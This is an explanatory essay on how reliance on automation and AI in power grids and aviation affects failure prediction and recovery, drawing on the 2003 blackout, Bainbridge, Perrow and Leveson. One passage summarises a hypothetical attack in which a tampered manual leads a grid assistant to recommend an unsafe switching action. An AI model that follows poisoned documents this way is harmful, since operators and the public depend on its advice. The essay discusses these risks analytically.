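# Human dependence on AI in complex infrastructure and its effect on prediction and control

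## What it means for an infrastructure operator to depend on automated decisions

Electric grids, air traffic networks, industrial plants, hospitals and transport fleets all use automation. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, uses that word for any device or system that independently does a job a human used to do. Some of these systems follow rules that engineers wrote, while others use artificial intelligence (AI) that developers trained on data. Researchers disagree about the effects of relying on them. Some think failures become harder to foresee and handle, because the machines are hard to understand and their human supervisors fall out of practice. Others think automation prevents more harm than it causes, or that the outcome depends on how engineers design a system and not on how much people rely on it.

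The dispute predates modern AI, and so does the case that best illustrates it, a power failure that involved no AI.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and into Ontario. An estimated 50 million people lost power, and parts of the United States were without it for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traced the start to the Ohio area of the utility FirstEnergy, and in large part to the company's control room.

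The operators running the grid there monitored it through an energy management system, a group of computers that collects readings from substations, displays them and raises an alarm when something needs attention. Shortly after 14:14 the alarm program stalled while processing a single event. New readings accumulated and overflowed its memory buffers. From then on no alarm reached the operators' screens or printers, and the system had no alarm to warn them that the alarm program had failed. Most of the rest of the system kept working, and it continued to send accurate data about FirstEnergy's grid to neighbouring grid operators.

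At 14:41 the server that hosted the alarm program failed. A backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. The servers automatically paged the utility's IT staff, who had the main server running again by 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every process working normally, but the alarm program was still frozen. The investigators found no sign that the IT staff told the control room about the server failures or checked with the operators that the alarms were working again.

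Meanwhile, at 15:05, a 345-kilovolt line, one of the main routes for power into Cleveland, touched an overgrown tree and shut off while carrying only 44% of its rated load. Two more lines hit trees and shut off for good at 15:32 and 15:41. Each loss pushed power onto the remaining lines.

American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, phoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 about a brief interruption on a line the two companies shared, and again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had received no alarms and so saw no problem. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to report. No operator told the IT staff that nothing on the computers seemed to be updating until 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. One operator's log records the loss of alarms at 14:14, but he may have written the entry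 later.

By then smaller lines were overloading and sagging. At 16:05:57 another 345-kilovolt line, Sammis-Star, shut off, and after that nobody could have stopped the cascade. According to the Task Force's modelling, cutting off 1,500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron before that moment could have averted the blackout. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts, about forty times as much. FirstEnergy's staff did not attempt the smaller cut because for most of the afternoon they did not know their system might need it.

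The alarm failure was one cause among several. The investigators also blamed the untrimmed trees, the utility's poor understanding of its own system's limits, and weak support from the regional coordinator, whose analysis tools were not working properly that day. FirstEnergy's operators had never trained for emergencies on a simulator. The trees would have been untrimmed even with a working alarm, and the case cannot show that automation causes blackouts. But an hour passed between the first of the three tree contacts and the point when the blackout could no longer be stopped, and the operators lost most of that hour because the alarm was silent and people trusted it.

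### Four functions a machine can take over

The alarm program did a small part of the operators' job. The scheme that engineers and psychologists use most to identify such parts comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do each to a different degree.

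The paper describes the choice of an action with a ten-step scale based on earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. On the lowest step, the person does everything. Near the middle, the machine proposes one action and carries it out if the person approves. One step up, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. On the highest step, it acts and ignores the person. The degree of automation is how much of the four functions, taken together, the machine performs. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose that degree by first considering its effects on people, such as their workload, skills and situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing now, what that means and what will happen next).

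Take a dispatcher in Ohio whose grid has just lost a major line.

Gathering information means collecting voltages, power flows and circuit breaker positions from the substations. Machines did all of this at FirstEnergy in 2003, and they mostly kept doing it correctly.

Analysis means working out what the readings imply. The alarm program did this in the simplest way, by comparing each reading with a limit. Contingency analysis, a more elaborate program, calculates which lines would overload if one more failed. FirstEnergy's version had had problems since 1995, so staff ran it manually when they had doubts about the state of the grid. Without alarms they had few doubts, and as far as the investigators could tell, nobody consulted it that afternoon.

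The dispatcher then has to choose a response. He can ask power stations to change their output. The regional coordinators can curtail power sales across the region, which typically takes 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect. The dispatcher can also cut off customers. In Ohio, people alone were responsible for choosing among these options.

To cut off customers, an operator opens breakers, remotely where the equipment allows it and otherwise by sending someone to do it. FirstEnergy could cut off only a small share of its customers remotely.

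Other utilities in parts of the US Northeast, Ontario and the West had gone further, with automatic schemes that disconnected customers under severe conditions engineers had defined in advance. These schemes performed all four functions without human involvement. FirstEnergy had no such scheme, but it did have protective relays, which also perform all four functions. They measure voltage and current on a line and open it in a fraction of a second when the readings resemble a short circuit. The Sammis-Star line was only overloaded, but its relays shut it off because they measured low voltage and very high current, as they would in a short circuit. The Task Force concluded that many relays across the region responded to overloads in the same way and made the cascade faster and wider.

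More automation might have prevented the blackout in Ohio, but other automation helped spread it that same afternoon. We can't tell from the degree of automation alone whether it will prevent a failure or spread one. That also depends heavily on which function the machine performs, what happens when it is wrong, and whether anyone has time to notice.

### Rules, training and dependence

Everything in the Ohio story ran on fixed rules. An engineer had set the limits in the alarm program and the settings in the relays, and another engineer could look them up. A learned system's behaviour comes instead from training on data.

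To forecast tomorrow's electricity demand with fixed rules, an engineer might write that demand rises by so many megawatts for each degree above 25°C. With a learned system, developers feed years of weather and consumption records into a training procedure, which adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the forecasts match the records. Nobody writes down the relation between heat and demand, and it is hard to work out from the numbers afterwards. *AI and Critical Systems*, by Laplante, Milojicic and colleagues, says that learned systems differ from ordinary software in that engineers use the result of training as a black box, and the training is only as good as the data. An opinion column in HSToday, *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, adds that such systems apply learned patterns in ways that people cannot always predict.

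A system with fixed rules can still fail unpredictably. FirstEnergy's IT staff had seen the alarm program fail before, but never in this way, and they neither recognised the fault nor knew how to correct it. Fixed rules do improve the chance of repair, because engineers can in principle trace a fault to a written instruction and change it. The usual remedy for a learned system is more training or different data, after which engineers have to test again whether the change has disrupted something else.

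An operator depends on an automated system when the service can no longer run acceptably, or at all, without it. A dispatcher who can go back to making the forecast himself and still keep the lights on uses the forecasting program but does not depend on it. By this definition, FirstEnergy's operators came close to depending on their alarms, since in the investigators' view no one can watch and understand everything that happens on a power grid at once. Had the operators known that the alarms were gone, they could have paged through one display after another, which is slow, and given more attention to the telephone. They missed that chance because the alarms failed without warning.

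An operator can come to depend on an automated system without anyone deciding that it should, as experienced staff retire, written procedures go out of date and the network grows too large for people to follow without the system. An operator can also depend on a system that controls nothing. The alarm program only informed people, yet 50 million customers depended on it working. Even if a company's AI only advises the people who act, the service may be unable to run without that advice.

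### What AI does in infrastructure now

Most of the AI that utilities and their regulators describe is advisory in this sense. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) reports that utilities use it to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results, and results that nobody can audit, are holding back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) lists facility inspection, outage modelling and customer service as uses.

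Planning is the other busy area. A company that wants to connect a new factory or data centre to the grid must wait while engineers calculate whether the wires can carry the load. At Southern California Edison this takes an engineer about six hours, but because of the queue the customer waits 30 to 35 days. *ThinkLabs AI Teams with Southern California Edison to Deploy Scalable Grid Solutions* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a vendor's announcement, claims that a trained model can produce recommendations and an engineering report in under 90 seconds. The figures are the vendor's own and come from a first phase on part of the utility's network. Another vendor, Air Space Intelligence (2026), announced in May that it would supply National Grid, which serves New York and Massachusetts, with recommendations on where to connect small generators and batteries, how to prepare for extreme weather and how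 to map outages.

In the same press release, the company claims that its AI "already manages over 40%" of US air traffic at major airlines. Government air traffic controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft apart, so the figure presumably refers to the airlines' planning of their own flights. It deserves some caution because it is the company's claim about itself.

Advice can come close to control when the person receiving it is short of time. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security risks of general-purpose AI in infrastructure, describes a hypothetical assistant that reads a grid company's manuals and incident reports and suggests switching operations. An attacker tampers with one of the documents, and the assistant recommends something unsafe that looks like normal procedure. A tired operator accepts the recommendation and is formally the one who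 made the decision.

Some systems act by themselves. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* says that grid operators in the United States and abroad have begun using AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, and that the grid is starting to run too fast for human operators to respond. Where that is true, people can no longer do the job by hand. RAND also describes AI on the customers' side of the meter. One kind continuously adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. Another shifts consumption to cheaper hours, for instance by waiting until evening to start a washing machine. Each of these decisions is tiny and does little harm if it is wrong, but together they change the demand that dispatchers have to meet.

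Accounts of other sectors are more general. An older article by Laplante and colleagues lists typical uses of AI in water treatment, pipelines, nuclear plants, railways and air traffic control, mainly predicting which component will fail next and working out why something failed. For telephone networks, they also list intruder detection. They include driverless railway lines at airports, though a driverless train can run on fixed rules alone. HSToday mentions transport networks that route traffic with AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) make the broadest claim in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, though a list of uses cannot establish such dependence. They also expect AI gradually to displace human labour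 and leave fewer opportunities for people to step in.

Much of the most ambitious work is still experimental:

- The Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connection planning, according to Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*.
- The US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects in July 2026, several of them on running the grid, as POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports. Among the work presented were models trained on voltages, power flows and frequencies. Their developers say these can finish in minutes connection studies that now take months or years.
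- A national laboratory and Amazon are going to test AI that helps operators through fast-moving emergencies, such as deciding where to shut off power during a wildfire. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes the tests, which will take place in the laboratory's own operating centre and not on a live grid.

It is hard to say how much utilities depend on automated decisions, and regulators do not know either. In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general asked the state's utility regulator for a review. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) quotes him as certain that utilities there use AI, but the extent of that use is not public. A month earlier, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. According to a headline in Utility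 Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the state cited a risk in "growing dependency". An inventory of systems will be a useful start, but to learn about dependence, the commission would also have to ask how long each utility could run without each system and when anyone last tried.

### Failing less often and recovering less well

Suppose that AI does become essential. Whether this makes infrastructure more dangerous depends on two quantities that people often run together: how often the automation fails, and how often the operator manages to recover when it does. If $F$ is the number of failures per year and $R$ is the probability that the operator recovers from a failure before it does harm, then the expected number of harmful events per year is

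$$H = F \times (1 - R).$$

In an invented example, Plant A has modest automation that fails ten times a year. Its operators get plenty of practice and recover 95% of the time, so the plant suffers 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 harmful events a year, or one every two years. Plant B has advanced automation that fails only once a year. Its operators are out of practice, the failures are strange, and they recover only 60% of the time. That gives 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 harmful events a year, or one every two and a half years.

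Plant B is safer, even though its operators are much worse at handling any given failure. It would stay safer as long as they recovered more than half the time, since at 50% the two plants are equally safe. At Plant B, automation can both reduce harm and make failures harder to control.

The managers have to estimate $R$, and each failure gives them one trial. Plant A has ten failures a year and Plant B has one, so managers at Plant B, the safer plant, collect evidence about recovery ten times more slowly. After ten years, Plant A's managers have about 100 trials, and their estimate of 95% has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 2 percentage points. Plant B's managers have ten trials and a standard error of about 15 points, so they cannot tell a recovery rate of 60% from the 50% at which their advantage disappears. To bring the standard error down to 5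 points, they would need about 96 failures, which would take about 96 years, and they will have replaced the software many times before then. Counting accidents does not help much either, because we would expect five at Plant A and four at Plant B over a decade, and chance could easily produce or reverse that difference.

Simulators can supply extra trials, but only of failures that someone has thought of. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before without a blackout. Those failures count as recoveries in the formula, but they revealed little about the failure of 14 August, which was of a new kind. A single value of $R$ averages over failures that may have little in common.

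The formula simplifies in two other ways. It counts every harmful event equally, although a blackout across two countries does more harm than a local outage, so a fuller version would multiply by the size of the harm. It also treats $F$ and $R$ as independent. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that they are connected, because operators who seldom have to step in lose the practice they need to do it well.

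## The case that dependence makes failures harder to foresee and handle

Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control. She reasoned from what psychologists already knew about attention and skill, not from an experiment of her own, and she focused on the person at the controls. A year later, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in a book about the systems themselves that some of them will produce accidents nobody can foresee, however good their operators are. Most of the case against dependence comes from these two arguments, and neither requires failures to become more frequent.

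### What the designer leaves to the operator

Bainbridge wrote that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate as much of his job as they can. He keeps the tasks they could not work out how to automate, whether or not those tasks suit a person or fit together. His two remaining duties are to watch that the machine works properly and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it doesn't.

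People are bad at monitoring displays on which very little happens. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention to one for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, and she asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working. Twenty years later, operators in FirstEnergy's control room did not notice that their alarms had stopped working. Making operators write readings in a log is a traditional way to keep them attentive, but people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

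Checking the machine's decisions is harder still. Companies often automate a fully specified decision because a computer can make it faster than a person and weigh more factors. The operator then can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was too poor for the task to begin with, it is not clear why anyone should trust it as a check.

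Taking over requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner. If the process starts to swing after he takes over, he will struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own correction. Something has probably already gone wrong by the time he takes over, so he needs more skill than usual.

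Operators also need knowledge of the process, because they have to use it to work out new strategies in unusual situations. People recall such knowledge less easily when they seldom use it. They also acquire it mainly by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching without practice does little good.

An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. Someone supervising an automated plant has no such period when an alarm sounds, so if he has to act at once, he acts on very little information.

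Finally, Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on manual skills the next generation of supervisors would never acquire. In 1983, many supervisors had once run the plants by hand. Some operators seem to have valued those skills more than their employers did. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

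Bainbridge also thought automation could make failures harder to foresee, because a controller that compensates for a fault hides it. Suppose a tank has a slowly worsening leak, and an automatic pump keeps the level constant by pumping a little more each day. The displayed level stays flat for weeks, then drops without warning once the pump reaches full power. A person topping up the tank by hand would probably have noticed that he was doing it more often.

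She proposed that a plant shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds, she argued, no operator can help, so the response must be automatic and reliable. If that isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. She worried about the cases in between, such as an aircraft in flight, which someone has to stabilise because it can't be switched off. For these she suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on simulators. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training to cover general strategies as well as particular responses.

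She therefore argues that skill fades unless the company pays to maintain it. But she also thought that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might need the greatest investment in training. Their managers have the least reason to think about training.

### Endsley's extension to AI

Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that Bainbridge's warnings still apply forty years later. She adds five of her own, which she explains in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*.

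Learned systems recognise statistical patterns and cope badly with situations outside their training data, so somebody has to watch them. Operators struggle to understand these systems, and further training changes them, so what an operator learned last year may no longer be true. People who only monitor such systems lose concentration and situation awareness, especially when the systems are working well. As a system improves, its remaining faults become harder to spot. General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT mix correct facts with invented ones in the same fluent prose, and readers can't easily tell how far to trust it.

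Progress in AI could weaken Endsley's starting point most, since developers keep extending what learned systems can handle, but it strengthens her point about the faults that remain. An operator whose forecasting program is badly wrong once a week soon learns what its errors look like, while one whose program is badly wrong once in ten years may have to handle a serious error without ever having seen one.

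Learned systems are also harder to understand than the controllers of 1983. Bainbridge argued that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and criteria the person can follow, at a speed they can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. Engineers who accept the lower efficiency can build a rule-based controller that meets this condition, but they often don't know how to make a learned system meet it.

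Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the same reasoning to AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps with little human involvement. They argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. An agent produces plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them and keeps asking for permission to continue, until its user approves requests without really reading them. Their examples come largely from programmers, who can usually undo a mistake, whereas a dispatcher who has opened a breaker often can't.

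### Accidents from ordinary faults

Perrow's argument would hold even if operators never lost their skills. He developed it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. According to his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, four things failed, three that had failed before and a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by responding as they had been trained to. More than half the core melted. All of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours later had not seen what was going on.

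Perrow calls this a system accident, or a normal accident. He uses "normal" to mean that the accident follows from the way the system is built, though he accepts that such accidents are rare. In *Normal Accidents* he traced them to two properties.

Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or can't quickly understand, which makes accidents hard to foresee. Tight coupling makes accidents hard to stop because the links between parts are so fast or rigid that trouble in one reaches others before anyone can step in.

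A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its departments affect one another in unexpected ways, but if a lecturer falls ill someone else can teach the class, and a dean can retract a bad decision. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, so when it fails everyone understands why, but nobody can isolate the failure. A chemical plant is both complex and tightly coupled. It may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in the first can appear as a puzzling temperature in the second, and the process keeps running while someone looks for the cause. By Perrow's definitions, many health care organisations are complex, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

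A power grid is harder to classify as tightly or loosely coupled. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), one power station can often substitute for another when demand is low, which loosens the coupling. But an abrupt change in supply or demand alters the frequency of the whole system, so instruments in Albany, New York, could register a disturbance in Atlanta. The coupling also varies with conditions. In Ohio, trouble spread slowly until the Sammis-Star line shut off, and then it spread too fast for anyone to act.

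Perrow argued that each safeguard added to prevent failures is another part that can fail or interact with the rest of the system. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. A backup can also fail for the same reason as the system it backs up, which engineers call common-cause failure. FirstEnergy's second server failed this way.

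A system that is both tightly coupled and complex is hard to manage because it needs both central and local control. Tight coupling leaves no time to consult, so decisions have to come from the people at the top, who alone see the whole system. But complexity produces small, strange faults that only the people near the equipment can make sense of. Perrow doubted that an organisation could have both kinds of control, and he concluded that society should abandon, scale back or redesign the systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

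He did not count the accidents at Chernobyl and Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as system accidents, because he thought designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in each. He also regarded ordinary component failures as vastly more common than system accidents. The 2003 blackout fits his definition only in part. The untrimmed trees were plain neglect, but the combination of a frozen alarm and a server that appeared healthy after its restart looks more like the system accident at Three Mile Island.

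Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) take this point further than Perrow did. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, they argue that people inside the organisations usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters, but social, political and economic pressures kept anyone from acting. If they are right, many failures that looked unforeseeable were unforeseen only by the people in charge, and preventing them depends more on whom organisations listen to than on how the machinery is structured.

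### The high-reliability objection

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karl Weick, objected that some organisations do dangerous, complicated work for years with very few serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, utility grid management and fire-fighting teams, which they called high-reliability organisations. In their account, such organisations value safety as much as performance, train continually, learn from near misses and keep people and equipment in reserve. The researchers also argued that these organisations avoid Perrow's dilemma, because shared training and culture lead people to make local decisions in the way the centre would want. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

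Perrow's defenders have two replies. The first is that the political scientist Scott Sagan examined accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and, by Perrow's account, found that high-reliability theory explained them less well than Perrow's theory did. The second is that the reliable organisations were never the kind of system Perrow meant. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) make this argument in detail in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, although they consider Perrow too pessimistic. Air traffic control is safe, they argue, because its designers deliberately loosened it, dividing the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that people in these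 organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is hardly possible in a system that is complex in Perrow's sense.

This reply is convincing for air traffic control but less so for grid management, another of the cases, where a disturbance can't be confined to one sector. It also risks making Perrow's theory untestable, because no record could count against the theory if every system with a good record turns out on inspection to be loosely coupled. To test it, someone would have to rate each system's coupling before looking at its accidents.

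*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams, 2021) describes how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two schools by considering time, which both had neglected. An accident that is inevitable in the long run matters little if it would take longer than the plant's lifetime to occur. In the meantime, a good safety record makes people complacent, and their daily practice drifts from the written procedures. The drift does no visible harm until an emergency requires everyone to work closely together again. By then they are out of practice, which is much the same problem Bainbridge described.

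### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of Dulac's co-authors, thinks both schools wrongly assume that accidents begin with a failure. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed although its parts worked as specified. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals. The software had instructions to treat such signals as a landing, so it shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. More reliable legs or a second copy of the software would not have prevented the crash.

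Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers and managers set constraints (for example, the engines must not shut off before touchdown) and build a structure of equipment, people and rules to enforce them. An accident means that this structure, which includes regulators and laboratories, was inadequate. In Walkerton, Canada, 2,400 people fell ill and seven died after the water supply was contaminated. The government had closed its water-testing laboratory, and nobody required the private laboratories that replaced it to report contamination to the relevant ministries, which contributed to the accident.

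In her account, every controller acts on a model of what it controls. The operator of a manual plant needs a model of the plant, while the supervisor of an automated plant also needs a model of the automation, including its current estimate of the plant's state. FirstEnergy's operators had both models wrong. They thought their lines were in order and their alarms were working.

Kroll and colleagues apply this view to AI. A benchmark score describes a component, and a component that is safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. Their example is a US model that selected patients for extra care. Its developers used the past cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The model worked as designed, and testing how well it predicted costs would not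 have revealed the harm.

David Woods, whom Dulac and colleagues place in the same systems school, studies brittle systems, which perform well within the range their designers prepared for but collapse abruptly beyond it. It is hard to tell from a system's average performance where that range ends. Woods thinks people usually supply the extra capacity a system needs beyond its limits, by improvising, borrowing resources or dropping less important goals. If he is right, a company that replaces operators because the automation performs well in ordinary conditions may be removing the capacity it needs to handle unusual ones.

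Leveson is less pessimistic than Perrow about what engineers can do. She and her colleagues point out that he considered only one remedy, redundancy, when designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system, or loosen the coupling between its parts. Designers can also prepare for an accident without foreseeing every cause, as shipbuilders do when they provide lifeboats.

### Why learned systems may be more complex and more tightly coupled

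Williams argues that giving AI components a broader role makes a system harder for its operators to understand and so increases normal accidents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports a similar argument by Matthijs Maas, who attributes the danger to the complexity and opacity of AI systems, how fast they interact, and the competing goals and commercial races of their developers.

Perrow's list of what makes a system complex includes limited understanding, indirect information, feedback loops and interacting controls. Learned systems can add all of these. For example, an AI that shifts household electricity use to cheaper hours changes demand. The utility's forecasting model then trains on the changed demand, its forecast influences prices, and the household systems respond to those prices. The loop as a whole may behave in a way no one designed, even when each program works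 as intended.

Williams gives an older example of how learning can introduce a new kind of failure. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers began to use adaptive controllers, which keep adjusting their own settings to match the process they control. Some ran smoothly for a long time, burst into violent oscillation and then became stable again. During the smooth period, so little happened that the data were not enough to determine the correct settings, and the settings drifted. The oscillation produced more informative data, which the controller used to correct its settings. A controller with fixed settings can't fail in this way. The designers could not predict the fault because it appeared only when the controller was running a real plant.

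Tight coupling is partly a matter of speed, since a system that acts in milliseconds leaves no time for anyone to step in. But Perrow's other features of tightly coupled systems include having only one way to reach the goal, little slack, and few substitutes for equipment or people, which comes close to describing dependence. A utility that can no longer forecast or dispatch without its AI has therefore become more tightly coupled, even if the AI is slow and only gives advice.

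AI can also loosen coupling. A forecast that warns a dispatcher of a shortage six hours earlier gives him more time to respond. The effect therefore depends on how AI is used. Perrow's two dimensions, complexity and coupling, have no agreed units, so nobody can add up the gains and losses for a whole grid. The argument is most persuasive for systems that act in real time and much less persuasive for the planning tools that utilities mostly describe today.

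One proposed way to loosen the coupling is to divide an AI system's work into small steps and have it ask permission before each. The newsletter *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control* recommends this for language models connected to other software. This approach has the problem Mitchell and colleagues describe, that people approve requests without reading them.

### Adoption that is hard to reverse

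Pendleton and colleagues doubt that utilities could stop using learned systems if these turned out to be more dangerous than expected. They argue that as AI becomes embedded in infrastructure, reversing course or fixing problems will become difficult and prohibitively costly, so safeguards have to come first. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since, but they remain connected.

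One reason is the loss of skilled workers. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) uses the example of COBOL, an old programming language that many US government systems still run on and few programmers now learn. When 24 million workers lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits flowing. RAND expects the same difficulty in grid operation, where people learn much of the work on the job and manuals cover little of it. Expecting automation could be enough to cause the shortage, since few people will spend years training for a job they think will disappear. RAND proposes a paid reserve of workers who take part in drills and regularly renew their qualifications.

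The COBOL case suggests that dependence becomes harder to reverse with each year of retirements, not that it is irreversible. The states found their programmers, at some cost and with some luck, because enough of them were still alive and willing to work. No single decision marks the point where going back becomes impossible.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) adds competition as a reason. It argues that organisations that keep people in charge will lose out to those that don't, and that the result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. This claim extends far beyond control rooms. The argument about competition also fits utilities imperfectly, because many are local monopolies. But their regulators and customers want lower bills, and backup operators who rarely run the system are an easy cost to cut.

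### Less practice and less time

The arguments about operators and about systems combine in a simple way. Suppose a failure becomes unstoppable after a time $T$. The operator needs time $N$ to notice it, $U$ to understand it and $A$ to act. He recovers if

$$N + U + A \le T,$$

and the recovery probability $R$ from the previous section is the probability that this holds. Bainbridge and Endsley give reasons to expect the left side to grow with dependence, because the operator watches less closely, has to build his picture from nothing and acts clumsily. Perrow gives reasons to expect $U$ to grow, because the failure is strange, and $T$ to shrink, because it spreads fast.

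Suppose operators in a control room need 30 minutes to recover from a fault and have 60. If they lose practice and need 50 minutes, they still recover in time. If they stay in practice but the system becomes faster and leaves them only 40 minutes, they also recover. If both changes happen, they need 50 minutes but have only 40, so they fail. A company that tested each change separately would miss this problem.

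The Ohio operators had about 61 minutes between the first tree contact and the loss of Sammis-Star. When one of them told the IT staff that the computers did not seem to be updating, 24 minutes remained. By then it was too late to curtail power sales across the region, and the operators could cut off few customers remotely. The operators Bainbridge described took 15 to 30 minutes just to get a feel for a plant that was running normally.

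Psychologists call one version of this pattern the lumberjack effect, in which more automation helps more when it works and hurts more when it fails. The inequality applies only to the harm when it fails, so someone could accept the whole argument and still want more automation if failures were then rare enough.

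## The case that more automation makes systems safer

People who favour automation argue that it should be judged by total harm. Having pilots who are very good at handling failures doesn't make passengers safer if failures are so frequent that more planes crash. Aviation is a good place to check whether automation has made failures rare enough to reduce total harm, because aircraft makers have been automating pilots' work since the 1950s and several organisations have counted the crashes.

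### Seventy years of automated cockpits

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations by their technology.

| Generation | In service from | What the cockpit added | Fatal accidents per million flights (ten-year average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots, dials and gauges | 2.45 (in 1981) |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 (in 2008) |
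| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 (in 2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with flight envelope protection | 0.04 (in 2025) |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers sit between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces of the wings and tail. Flight envelope protection software limits any command that would stall or overstress the aircraft.

Other counts use different criteria but show the same trend. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives a fatal accident rate 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in the previous decade. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also counts turboprops and reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, put the 2025 rate at 0.11 fatal accidents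 per million departures, as quoted in Human Progress' *Global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025*.

Deaths vary a lot from year to year. IATA counted 394 deaths on board in 2025, about twice the five-year average, 241 of them in one crash, Air India flight 171. Airbus and Boeing leave that crash out of their figures because investigators have not yet classified its cause. Including it would add less than 0.01 to the rate for generation 4.

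Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture for the improvement over these decades. In the 1980s airlines adopted crew resource management, which trains crews to work as a team, and from the 1990s the industry paid more attention to how whole organisations manage risk. IATA's regional figures suggest that these factors matter a great deal. In 2021–2025, jets registered in Africa had 5.37 accidents of all kinds per million flights, compared with 0.14 for those registered in North Asia. Older aircraft and worse runways may explain some of that gap, but it is far too wide for cockpit technology alone to explain.

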